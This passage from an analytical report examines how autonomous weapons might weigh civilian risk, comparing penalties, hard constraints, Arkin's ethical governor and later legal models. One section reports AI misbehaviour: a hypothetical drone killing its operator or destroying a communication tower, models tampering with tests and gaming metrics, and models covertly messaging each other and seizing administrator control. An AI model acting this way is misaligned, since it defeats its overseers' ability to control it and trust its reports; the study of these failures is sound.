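| Small missile | 10 | 2% |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0% |

If the chance of damaging the hospital must not exceed 2%, the weapon fires the small missile. If the designer instead subtracts 12 from an option's score for each percentage point of risk, the bomb scores −30 and the missile −14, so the weapon holds fire. If the convoy is then found to be twice as valuable, the bomb's score rises to 180 − 120 = 60, and the weapon drops it near the hospital. Under the 2% limit, the weapon still fires the small missile, however valuable the convoy is.

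In the original table, no penalty makes the weapon choose the small missile. The bomb scores highest if the penalty is below 9 per percentage point, and holding fire scores highest if it is above 9. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that penalties can fail in the same way when engineers train neural networks. In their example, every penalty leads to one of two extremes, never to the best permitted solution between them.

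A limit is also easier to check than a penalty. Testers can measure whether a weapon keeps the risk to the hospital at or below 2%, but a penalty of 12 doesn't correspond to any particular level of risk. Lowering the penalty from 12 to 8 would make the weapon use the bomb, yet Ramirez and colleagues point out that such a change can pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for mere preferences, which for a weapon might include saving fuel. They also warn that a system that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

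Constraints also have drawbacks. If the missile's risk to the hospital were 2.1%, the weapon would have to rule out the missile even if using it would save a thousand people. A limit on the risk of each attack also allows the total risk to grow over many attacks (see the previous section).

### The ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind for weapons is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built as a prototype in 2009 with funding from the US Army. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it applies four tests:

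1. The perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty score. The score must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. No prohibition may apply. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war and stay in force for every mission, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for one mission.
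3. At least one rule of engagement must require the attack, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
4. The governor must find a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage acceptable.

The third test makes the governor more restrictive than an expected-utility calculation, which favors an attack whenever attacking scores higher than holding fire. In a chapter published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin says the obligation required by this test comes from a human commander. The more broadly the commander words it, the less it restrains the weapon. For example, "Enemy convoys must be engaged" covers every enemy convoy in the area, including ones the commander would have left alone.

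For the fourth test, the governor starts with the most effective weapon on board. It discards release positions that would break a prohibition and searches the rest for the one that would cause the least harm. If that harm is too high for the military necessity of the target, or no position is permitted, it tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

This procedure minimises harm only among the positions for one weapon. Suppose a large bomb would probably kill one civilian, which the governor counts as acceptable, and a small missile would kill none. The governor stops its search at the bomb and never evaluates the missile. The legal duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander with both available might have to use the missile if it could achieve the military objective.

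### The numbers behind the yes-or-no rules

The governor's main rule begins "IF Target is Sufficiently Discriminated". This condition is met when the certainty score reaches the mission threshold, so it depends partly on how much doubt the person setting the threshold accepts. Under the firing-threshold formula, an officer who sets it at 90% is treating hitting a civilian as 9 times as bad as missing a lawful target, even if the officer chose 90% because it sounded cautious. At 95%, the ratio is 19.

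The rule also discards information about how certain the identification is, because once a target passes, the published procedure treats 91% certainty the same as 99.9%. If a convoy carries ten people and has a 9% chance of being civilian, destroying it causes 0.9 expected civilian deaths through misidentification alone. The governor calculates collateral damage as if the classifier had identified the target correctly, so its estimate leaves these deaths out.

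The phrase "too high given military necessity" similarly conceals an exchange rate. The prototype used a grid, which Arkin and colleagues called purely hypothetical:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Raising a target from level 2 to level 3 makes medium damage acceptable, so an officer who rates targets generously can permit more civilian deaths without changing any rule. At level 5, the grid allows any amount of damage, and only the separate prohibitions, such as the one protecting hospitals, would still stop the attack.

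### What the simulation tested

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that proposed to attack every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where the drone could attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

In the other scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor chose a 500-pound bomb and a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's invented data, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while each missile had a 20% chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. If the missiles succeeded or failed independently, the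 four together had a 59% chance of destroying the convoy and might well have spared the taxi. A commander could reasonably prefer either option, but the governor chose the bomb because of the order in which it searched the options.

These scenarios show that the program can apply its rules as written, but not how often it would recognise a funeral, a taxi or a soldier. Arkin and colleagues called accurate identification "despite the fog of war" a major assumption of their research, and had not yet settled how the weapon would combine evidence about a target. The cemetery was also marked on the drone's map, and the same prohibition would not have applied to a funeral in an unmarked field.

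### Checking the mission before launch

The governor examines each attack as it arises, but engineers can also check a whole mission plan beforehand. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which a mission is a chart of goals. Each goal can end in three ways: success, final failure, or the discovery that continuing would break a constraint. The third outcome might lead to another goal or to a human commander. The plan can require the commander's approval before any use of lethal force.

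The chart is also a set of logical statements, so a program can try to prove that no path through it breaks a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues prefer this approach to designs that learn from numerical rewards, because in those designs the reward for completing a mission may outweigh ethical behaviour.

The proof assumes that the vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a constraint. If its camera misses one hospital sign in twenty, the vehicle will enter some hospital grounds even though the proof is valid. Like the firm rules discussed earlier, the method therefore works best for constraints that the vehicle can check from its position alone.

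### The Zurek, Kwik and van Engers model

A more recent design, described in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), follows the law more closely. It starts from the steps NATO commanders follow when choosing targets and turns the legal checks in those steps into filters. The software lists the available decisions, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. It removes those aimed at unlawful targets, then predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and their probabilities. It scores each result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians, and takes probability-weighted averages, as in an expected-utility calculation.

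Each decision must then pass five tests. The first three are clearer in an earlier paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*.

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Choice of target, Article 57(3) | No other target offers similar advantage with less harm to civilians |
| Proportionality | Harm divided by advantage is no more than a limit, p |
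| Minimisation | No other decision has a lower ratio of harm to advantage |
| Commander's goals | The decision reaches the minimum scores the commander has set |
| Treaties | The weapon and the way of using it are not banned |

The software ranks the surviving decisions by military advantage and chooses the first. If none survives, it does not attack.

The proportionality test is written as a hard constraint, but it still trades harm against advantage. Requiring harm ÷ advantage ≤ p is the same as requiring advantage − harm ÷ p ≥ 0. If p is 0.5, the test permits exactly those attacks that would score at least as high as holding fire if each unit of harm cancelled two units of advantage. A large enough advantage can therefore justify any amount of harm, as it could with a penalty. The legal rule has a similar structure, so this is not a mistake, but the filter protects civilians near a valuable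 target much less than the word "constraint" suggests.

As printed in 2023, the proportionality test would reject attacks for having too much military advantage. This is evidently a mistake, since the earlier version is correct, but the same mistake in a weapon's code would reverse the rule.

The way the tests combine causes another problem. As an invented example, suppose p is 0.5 and the commander requires an advantage of at least 5.

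| | Expected advantage | Expected civilian harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Guided missile | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Small drone | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bomb fails the proportionality test. Only the drone passes the minimisation test, because it has the lowest ratio, but it would not achieve the commander's goal. If the software applies every test to the full list, as the formulas do, no option passes them all and the software does not attack. A human commander would probably consider only options that could achieve the goal, and would choose the missile. Designers can fix this by testing for the goal first. Even then, the minimisation test usually leaves only one option, so the final ranking by military advantage rarely affects the choice.

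### What the model learns and what it leaves open

Zurek and colleagues divide the software into two parts. The "cognitive" part recognises objects, predicts results and scores them, and it may use machine learning. The "reasoning" part applies the legal tests using explicit rules, so an investigator can see which test an attack passed or failed. A commander can also delegate only some of the work, for instance judging proportionality personally and leaving the drone to minimise harm.

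With this division, the easiest part to inspect is the comparison with the limit, which is also the easiest part to write. An investigator could see that an attack passed because its ratio was 0.3 and the limit was 0.5, but whether 0.3 was right depends on the scores, which may come from a neural network. Zurek and colleagues suggest either calculating the scores from facts such as the size of the weapon and the number of people nearby, or training a program on results that people have scored. They admit that commanders who agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten may still disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying an occupied hotel. Because of this disagreement, a program trained on people's scores would probably learn an average that nobody had chosen.

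They call this scoring the key technical and moral challenge, but do not solve it. They also assume a working distinction filter, though they acknowledge that recognising a civilian who has joined the fighting is much harder than telling a military aircraft from a civil one. They do not settle whether people who supply formulas or scored examples thereby control the weapon.

The model also allows the software to ignore results that have no "reasonable chance" of occurring. Lazar's objection to ignoring small risks applies here too, since designers can leave a danger out of the calculation by splitting it into several results that are each unlikely.

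### Goal functions set by authorities

Researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO have proposed putting more of the weapon's values into the calculation and making public authorities responsible for them. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, in *Governing ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent systems*, call the result a goal function, a formula that combines several goals with a weight for each. It is a utility function with named authors:

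| Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war, preferably for every kind of mission |
| Government and military leadership | Set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for one mission |
| Commander | Combines these into a mission goal function |
| Manufacturer | Tests whether the machine follows the goal functions |
| Courts | Decide who is accountable if something unlawful happens |

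The machine works out which course of action best fits the mission goal function and explains it to the commander, who can approve or veto it. The machine must never change the function.

Elands and colleagues prefer calculating within fixed limits to using rules alone because nobody can write a rule for every situation, and because conflicting rules require a trade-off anyway. For weapons, rules conflict mainly when one of them demands action, since holding fire usually satisfies every prohibition at once. For example, a rule to defend a convoy can conflict with a rule not to fire near a school, and somebody then has to decide which takes priority.

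The proposal's main strength is that it makes someone accountable for numbers that would otherwise be hidden. In the ethical governor, an engineer could choose the grid of acceptable damage. Under the Dutch scheme, a legislature would have to vote on the ethical weights, and journalists or campaigners could read them. Voters who disliked the weights could complain to the legislators responsible.

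The weights would still leave some value judgements unsettled. Elands and colleagues note that the machine could compare courses of action by their average result or by their worst. Suppose one course has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, and another is certain to gain 3. The first has the better average, 7, but the second has the better worst case. The weights do not determine which method to use, so a programmer might make that choice instead of the legislature.

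Under the rules for human intervention, anyone who overrides the machine's plan would be accountable for disregarding limits set by higher authorities, and might have to justify the override to the judicial authorities. This could stop a reckless commander, but it also gives a cautious operator a reason to let a doubtful attack go ahead. The experiments described earlier suggest that people often defer to a machine even without that pressure.

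Elands and colleagues suggest hard-coding some rules as a "red line", which would bring their scheme closer to the governor. The machine would sometimes have to choose an action with lower utility, but people would trust it more and understand it more quickly. They call this an "interesting option", but for a weapon it seems more like a necessity. Without such rules, even a heavy weight on protecting hospitals is only a penalty, which a commander could override by giving a mission goal more weight.

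The idea of an ethical goal function comes partly from Aliman and Kester. Their *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) warns that a machine may satisfy such a function in ways people find appalling unless the function accounts for context. TNO researchers have since made more modest claims for the method. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) lists goal functions as one of many methods, alongside operator training, bans on use in cities and a fence around the machine's workplace. It argues that no method can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation, and that people struggle to put their values into words. It therefore recommends that legislators, designers and users keep revising the system after it enters service.

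### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent designs differ on whether to use constraints or penalties. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes an architecture, not specific to weapons, that separates morality from goals. One module determines which types of action are permissible, another pursues the machine's goals using only those types, and a guard checks each concrete action. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies Arkin's idea to robot arms, combining a learned estimate of ethical risk with logical checks.

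Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, also build on Arkin's governor but replace the hard bar with a penalty. Their filter changes a planned action as little as possible while reducing its violations of a set of norms. It minimises

(size of the change)² + η × (size of the remaining violation)

where η is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a drone's planned path goes 10 metres inside a hospital zone. With η at 10, the best compromise moves the path 5 metres and leaves it 5 metres inside. With η at 20, the path moves just outside, but one that started 15 metres inside would still end up 5 metres inside.

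Batzorig and colleagues intend these gradual corrections for norms such as privacy and fairness, which are hard to express as yes-or-no rules. A hard constraint is better for a zone that nobody may enter. Their idea of judging a series of actions together and keeping a running total of violations is more useful for weapons, because Arkin's governor evaluates each attack separately and would not detect many small breaches adding up.

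Some designers now write the constraints in ordinary language. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a language model that helps run a military checkpoint and retrieves its rules from a stored list. One rule forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". Another limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects that non-combatants are present. "Confirmed" and "suspected" each stand for an unstated probability, as "sufficiently discriminated" did in 2009. Arkin's threshold was a number that an officer could look up and change, but the meaning of these words depends on how the language model interprets them, unless somebody defines them.

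Engineers can stop some violations without relying on the model's interpretation. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a separate checker can examine each command before the system executes it and block any that lacks the required authorisation. Without such a checker, if a system's outputs vary from run to run, engineers can guarantee only a stated probability that it will obey a rule. At 99.9%, about one run in every 1,000 could still violate the rule.

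Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would give such checks a legal form. They propose writing rules of engagement and mission plans as clauses that a computer evaluates before each act. Some engagements would need approval from several officers, and a registered person or organisation would be answerable for each AI system. They leave lethal weapons to a later paper, so it is not yet clear how a clause would handle a doubtful target.

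In a simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), a calculated limit forced planners to delay, revise or abandon an attack. A planner and an AI system assessed proportionality together, and the score was positive for only 44% of the time available for the attack. The result depends on invented settings, but it suggests that a weapon would need to repeat the test until the moment it fires, because an attack that passes at launch may no longer pass an hour later.

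### Objections and replies

Many lawyers doubt that software can apply distinction and proportionality, because both require judgements about particular circumstances. Kwik and colleagues reply that, from a programming point of view, the legal tests can be written down and linked together. They deliberately built their model on optimistic assumptions and make no claim about whether engineers could build each part. Their argument therefore addresses the objection that the law has no logical structure, but not the more common doubt about whether a machine can tell a fighter from a farmer.

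Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, objects to the numbers themselves, arguing that heavy reliance on computational models can displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey holds that commanders must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. Zurek and colleagues can reply that their model includes tests for minimising harm and that a commander may leave the scoring to people. This reply is fair for an attack that people plan over several days, but much weaker for a drone out of radio contact, which has to use whatever scores it already holds.

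Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially, and that an army cannot comply with the law if it fields a system it does not sufficiently understand. Hard constraints partly answer this objection. Engineers may be able to prove that a checker blocks every command to fire outside a marked area, without predicting everything else the weapon might do. They cannot prove that it blocks every attack on civilians, because that check depends on the classifier to identify them.

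Arkin accepted in 2017 that research on ethical machines was at a very early stage and that battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away", but still expected that robots might eventually do better than soldiers. This was partly because, as noted earlier, an uncrewed weapon can risk holding fire when it is unsure. The governor allows this caution only if somebody sets the threshold high enough and accepts that more enemy fighters will escape.

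## Wrong values, deceptive enemies and repeated errors

A weapon can calculate expected utility correctly and still make a terrible choice. Its designers may have left something important out of the utility function, an enemy may be manipulating the evidence, or a fault that is rare in one weapon may appear in many at once.

### Why an optimiser gives up what has no value

In this example with invented numbers, a drone has 60 minutes of flight time to hunt rocket launchers. It takes 4 minutes to find and attack each one, and another 2 minutes to check for people nearby. An attack kills 0.3 civilians on average without the check and 0.05 with it.

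| | Launchers destroyed | Civilians killed | Utility if only launchers count | Utility if each civilian death also counts as −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 15 | 4.5 | 15 | −7.5 |
| Always check | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

If the designers' score counts only launchers, the drone never checks for civilians, because checking uses up flight time and adds nothing to the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimises only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, which can be disastrous if people care about one of them.

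Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this. In their model, people value several goods that compete for limited resources, and a machine's utility function includes only some of them. The machine's utility is at its maximum only when every omitted good is as low as it can go. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the machine could increase its utility by reducing that good slightly and using the resources to produce more of an included one.

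They also prove that people can end up worse off than if they had never switched the machine on. This happens if the goods omitted from the utility function can fall far enough and gains in the included goods cannot make up for the losses indefinitely. In their example, a website's designers reward advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. An incomplete utility function may therefore do little harm when the planner is weak but a lot when it is strong.

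The proof depends on the goods competing. A drone that hunts warships far from land doesn't endanger schools, so leaving schools out of its utility function does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they keep revising the function as results come in. For a weapon, revision would help limit gradual harm, such as wear on a town's roads, but it would not prevent deaths on the first flight.

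### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known example of a weapon with the wrong utility function is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone killed the operator for blocking its attacks. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

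The Air Force said it had run no such simulation, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton then said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, according to a correction quoted by PolitiFact. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that he still called the outcome plausible. The story is therefore no evidence of how any real drone behaves, but its logic is easy to check. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them.

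| | Points without a penalty | Points with a penalty of 50 for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator and attack all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroy the tower and attack all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The penalty protects the operator, but the drone's scoring still gives the tower no value. The trainers could add a penalty for destroying the tower, but they would then have to think of the next loophole. Awarding points only for sites the operator has approved would be better, since the drone would then gain nothing by silencing the operator. But a drone that could influence its operator might score higher by making doubtful sites look more dangerous than they are. Hard constraints on what the drone may attack would close off some of these options.

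The story also requires a drone that can choose from many actions and predict that destroying a tower will stop the operator's orders. A weapon that can only choose whether to fire at the vehicle in front of it has far fewer ways to exploit a bad utility function.

### AI systems that pursue the score

Plenty of evidence from outside the military shows that AI systems can be given the wrong values. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the score is a flawed measure of success, training can strengthen behaviour that exploits the flaw. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

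METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI models that were supposed to write software but tampered with the tests that scored their work. METR, which evaluates AI models, found this in 0.7% of one model's runs on a large set of tasks, but in every run on one task. When METR asked that model ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. According to a table in Rogero (2026), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, the model planned to cheat in 80% of runs, whether or not it was told not to.

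The problem also occurs outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings. In one, a model acting as a salesperson could reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belonged to someone else. Every leading model they tested gamed the measure at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning, the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Explicit instructions not to exploit the flaw reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

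Rogero also describes a case that resembles Hamilton's story. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in July and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, then attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. The studies Rogero reviews disagree on whether more capable models generally cheat more.

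None of these systems was a weapon, and they did not necessarily calculate expected utility. METR notes that models receive no reward during its tests, so they presumably learned the behaviour in training. The evidence is most relevant to a weapon that learns from scores in a simulator. If the simulator awards points for every hit on a tank, for example, the software may learn to keep firing at wrecks. If people write a short list of utilities by hand, the main danger is that they leave something out, which a reviewer has some chance of spotting.

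### When the enemy chooses the evidence

A standard expected-utility calculation assumes that the conditions affecting a weapon's evidence, such as fog, do not change in response to how the weapon works. But an enemy who learns what the weapon is designed to detect can change what its sensors record.

Suppose that, in tests, 2% of armoured vehicles and 40% of civilian lorries have canvas covers. If the two kinds of vehicle are equally common, a covered vehicle has about a 5% chance of being armoured. If the enemy learns this and covers half its armoured vehicles, the correct probability rises to 56%. A weapon that still uses the test figures, which were accurate until the enemy adapted, will let the covered vehicles pass. If its designers update the figures, a canvas cover will no longer help protect lorry drivers.

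An enemy can also provoke an attack on civilians, perhaps to win support abroad. Suppose a classifier mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher in one in every 1,000 combinations of colour, load and viewing angle. If each combination is equally common in ordinary traffic, the error rate there is 0.1%. But an enemy who discovers one of those combinations may be able to cause the error almost every time, so a low average error rate is much less reassuring when an enemy is looking for them.

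Additional Protocol I allows camouflage and decoys, but it prohibits pretending to be a civilian in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. If one side breaks this rule, the other still has its full duties to civilians. A designer therefore can't treat civilian lives as less important because the enemy hides among them.

*Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that conventional risk analysis cannot represent an intelligent adversary's strategic thinking. Game theory can, because it works out each side's best choice given what the other side does. Suppose drones can inspect civilian-looking lorries, and the enemy can either hide ammunition in one or send it by a slower military convoy. A hidden load that gets through is worth 10 to the enemy, a discovered one −10, and the convoy 2. If the drones inspect a share *q* of the lorries, hiding a load is worth

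10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 10 − 20*q*

This equals 2 when *q* is 40%. The enemy does better by hiding ammunition if the drones inspect fewer than 40% of the lorries, and by using the convoy if they inspect more. If each inspection lowers the drones' side's utility by 1 and finding a load raises it by 10, inspecting is worthwhile only when more than 10% of the lorries carry ammunition.

A planner who looks only at past data will keep repeating the same cycle. Frequent inspections find nothing, so the planner cuts them, and the enemy starts hiding ammunition again. The situation is stable only if the drones inspect 40% of the lorries at random and 10% of the lorries carry ammunition. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

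This solution assumes that each side knows what the other wants. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) considers that unrealistic when both sides conceal information. It proposes that the planner assign probabilities to the enemy's utilities, beliefs and way of reasoning, use these to predict what the enemy will do, and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. In the lorry example, the convoy might be worth −4 to the enemy instead of 2, in which case the drones would have to inspect 70% of the lorries to discourage hiding. A planner who thinks both values equally likely can weigh the burden of the extra inspections against the 50% chance that they are necessary.

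This approach keeps expected utility but makes it depend on guesses about how the enemy thinks. Banks and colleagues say that the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest part to get. The planner still cannot assign a probability to a trick that nobody on the planner's side has thought of.

### One fault in a hundred weapons

If an army launches 100 weapons, each with a 1% chance of a grave error, the weapons may err independently or share a fault that makes them all err together.

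| | Independent errors | Errors together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | less than one in ten million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 errors | practically zero | 1% |

Testing each weapon separately gives the same 1% in both cases. An article on the Hungarian website Corvinák therefore argues that armies should assess the total risk from all weapons that share hardware and software.

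Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack their own side. Possible causes include hacking, enemy manipulation or an ordinary software error. If a weapon needs approval for each attack, the operator can stop after the first mistake. Without that safeguard, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Defense One (2015) compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes.

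*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that institutions using the same model have perfectly correlated errors. For weapons, this is true only if they receive the same input. Identical drones over different towns receive different inputs, but they are more likely to fail together after a heavy snowfall, a faulty software update or a change in the enemy's camouflage. Errors can also spread between weapons that had no common fault. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues mention malfunctions that set off a chain reaction of unintended attacks.

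Buying software from several suppliers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 33%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Figures from a multiple-choice test of language models do not carry over directly to weapons, but the two radar networks described earlier also shared a weakness.

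Identical software has one advantage. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is mainly about hiring, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) suggest that faults may be easier to find and correct when everybody uses one algorithm. Suppose the 100 weapons fly one at a time and a commander grounds the fleet after the first error, so that at most one occurs. The expected number of errors falls from 1 to 0.01 if any fault is shared and would appear on every flight, but only to 0.63 if errors are independent. Launching a few weapons first is therefore an easy precaution, provided that somebody checks the results.

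Hedden and Raghavan also show that combining several algorithms into one can preserve the benefits of diversity. If each weapon ran three programs that each erred 1% of the time, independently of one another, and followed the majority, its error rate would fall to about 0.03%. If the three programs always made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 1%.

### Whether a weapon should be averse to risk

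If every error counts as −1, the two fleets have the same expected utility. Many people would still consider the second fleet worse, and expected utility can often reflect that judgment. A hundred errors at once might destroy a friendly brigade or start a war, which a hundred scattered errors would not. If the designers count a hundred simultaneous errors as −1,000 instead of −100, the second fleet's expected utility falls to −10, while the first fleet's stays at about −1.

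Some people would go further and give extra weight to bad outcomes whatever their utilities. One rule used in finance uses only the average of the worst cases. In the worst 1% of cases, the independent fleet makes 4.4 errors on average and the other fleet makes 100. Such a rule is attractive because it does not rely on designers having correctly judged how bad a catastrophe would be. Ordinary people are also often averse to risk, and this is not obviously irrational.

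The main argument against risk aversion is that it can lead to much worse total results over many decisions. Suppose an air defence system can either save 4 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 10. A risk-averse designer might prefer the certain option, which saves 4,000 people over 1,000 independent attacks. The gamble saves about 5,000 and is almost certain to save more than 4,000. But if the gamble depends on an untested component that either works in every attack or fails in every attack, there is a 50% chance of saving nobody in any of them. Risk aversion is much easier to defend in that case, because repetition no longer evens out the results.

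In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that judging decisions together rather than singly can make an important difference whenever there is risk, even if the decisions do not affect one another. A commander with one drone faces a single gamble, while the ministry that buys 1,000 drones can consider their combined results. Human intuition does not settle how cautious the software should be. In a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma points out that people's attitudes to small gambles are often inconsistent with their attitudes to large ones. This inconsistency is irrational under expected utility theory, but the theory does not identify which attitude should change.

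### Whether a weapon should assume the worst

The simplest worst-case rule, called maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the report's first example, the worst outcome of attacking was −100 and the worst outcome of holding fire was −5. Under maximin, the weapon would hold fire even if it calculated a 99.9999% probability that the vehicle was a lawful target.

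Maximin can make a weapon extremely aggressive, even though it sounds safe. Suppose shooting down an unidentified aircraft could kill 200 passengers, while holding fire could let an attacker kill 3,000 people. A weapon using maximin would shoot down every unidentified aircraft, even if only one in a million was an attacker, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are.

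A more moderate rule considers a range of probabilities and compares the lowest expected utility that each action has within it. In the first example, attacking was the better choice at a probability of 90%. If the planner knows only that the probability lies somewhere within a range, the results are:

| Range of probabilities | Lowest expected utility of attacking | Lowest expected utility of holding fire | Choice |
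|---|---|---|---|
| 88% to 92% | −3.2 | −4.6 | Attack |
| 85% to 95% | −6.5 | −4.75 | Hold fire |

This rule responds sensibly to poor evidence, since more uncertainty can be enough to stop an attack. It is most useful against a deceptive enemy, when past frequencies are unreliable. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the range, and an officer who wants to attack can narrow it. Including every conceivable deception may bring the rule close to maximin. Banks and colleagues also criticise game theory for assuming that opponents will do the most damage possible, which leads to "pessimistic and expensive" solutions. Real enemies are often less ruthless or less calculating. A defender who assumes the worst of every decoy may run out of interceptors before the real missiles arrive.

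For most weapons, the moderate rule seems more sensible as an extra check than as a replacement for expected utility. If an attack looks best at 90% but not at 85%, and nobody can tell which figure is right, the weapon could hold fire or ask for more evidence. That is reasonable when waiting endangers only the weapon, but if it endangers a crowded city, the check has to include the people who may die if the weapon does nothing.

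Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues would leave this to a forum that includes many of the affected groups, but acknowledge that the relevant community is hard to define for international rules.
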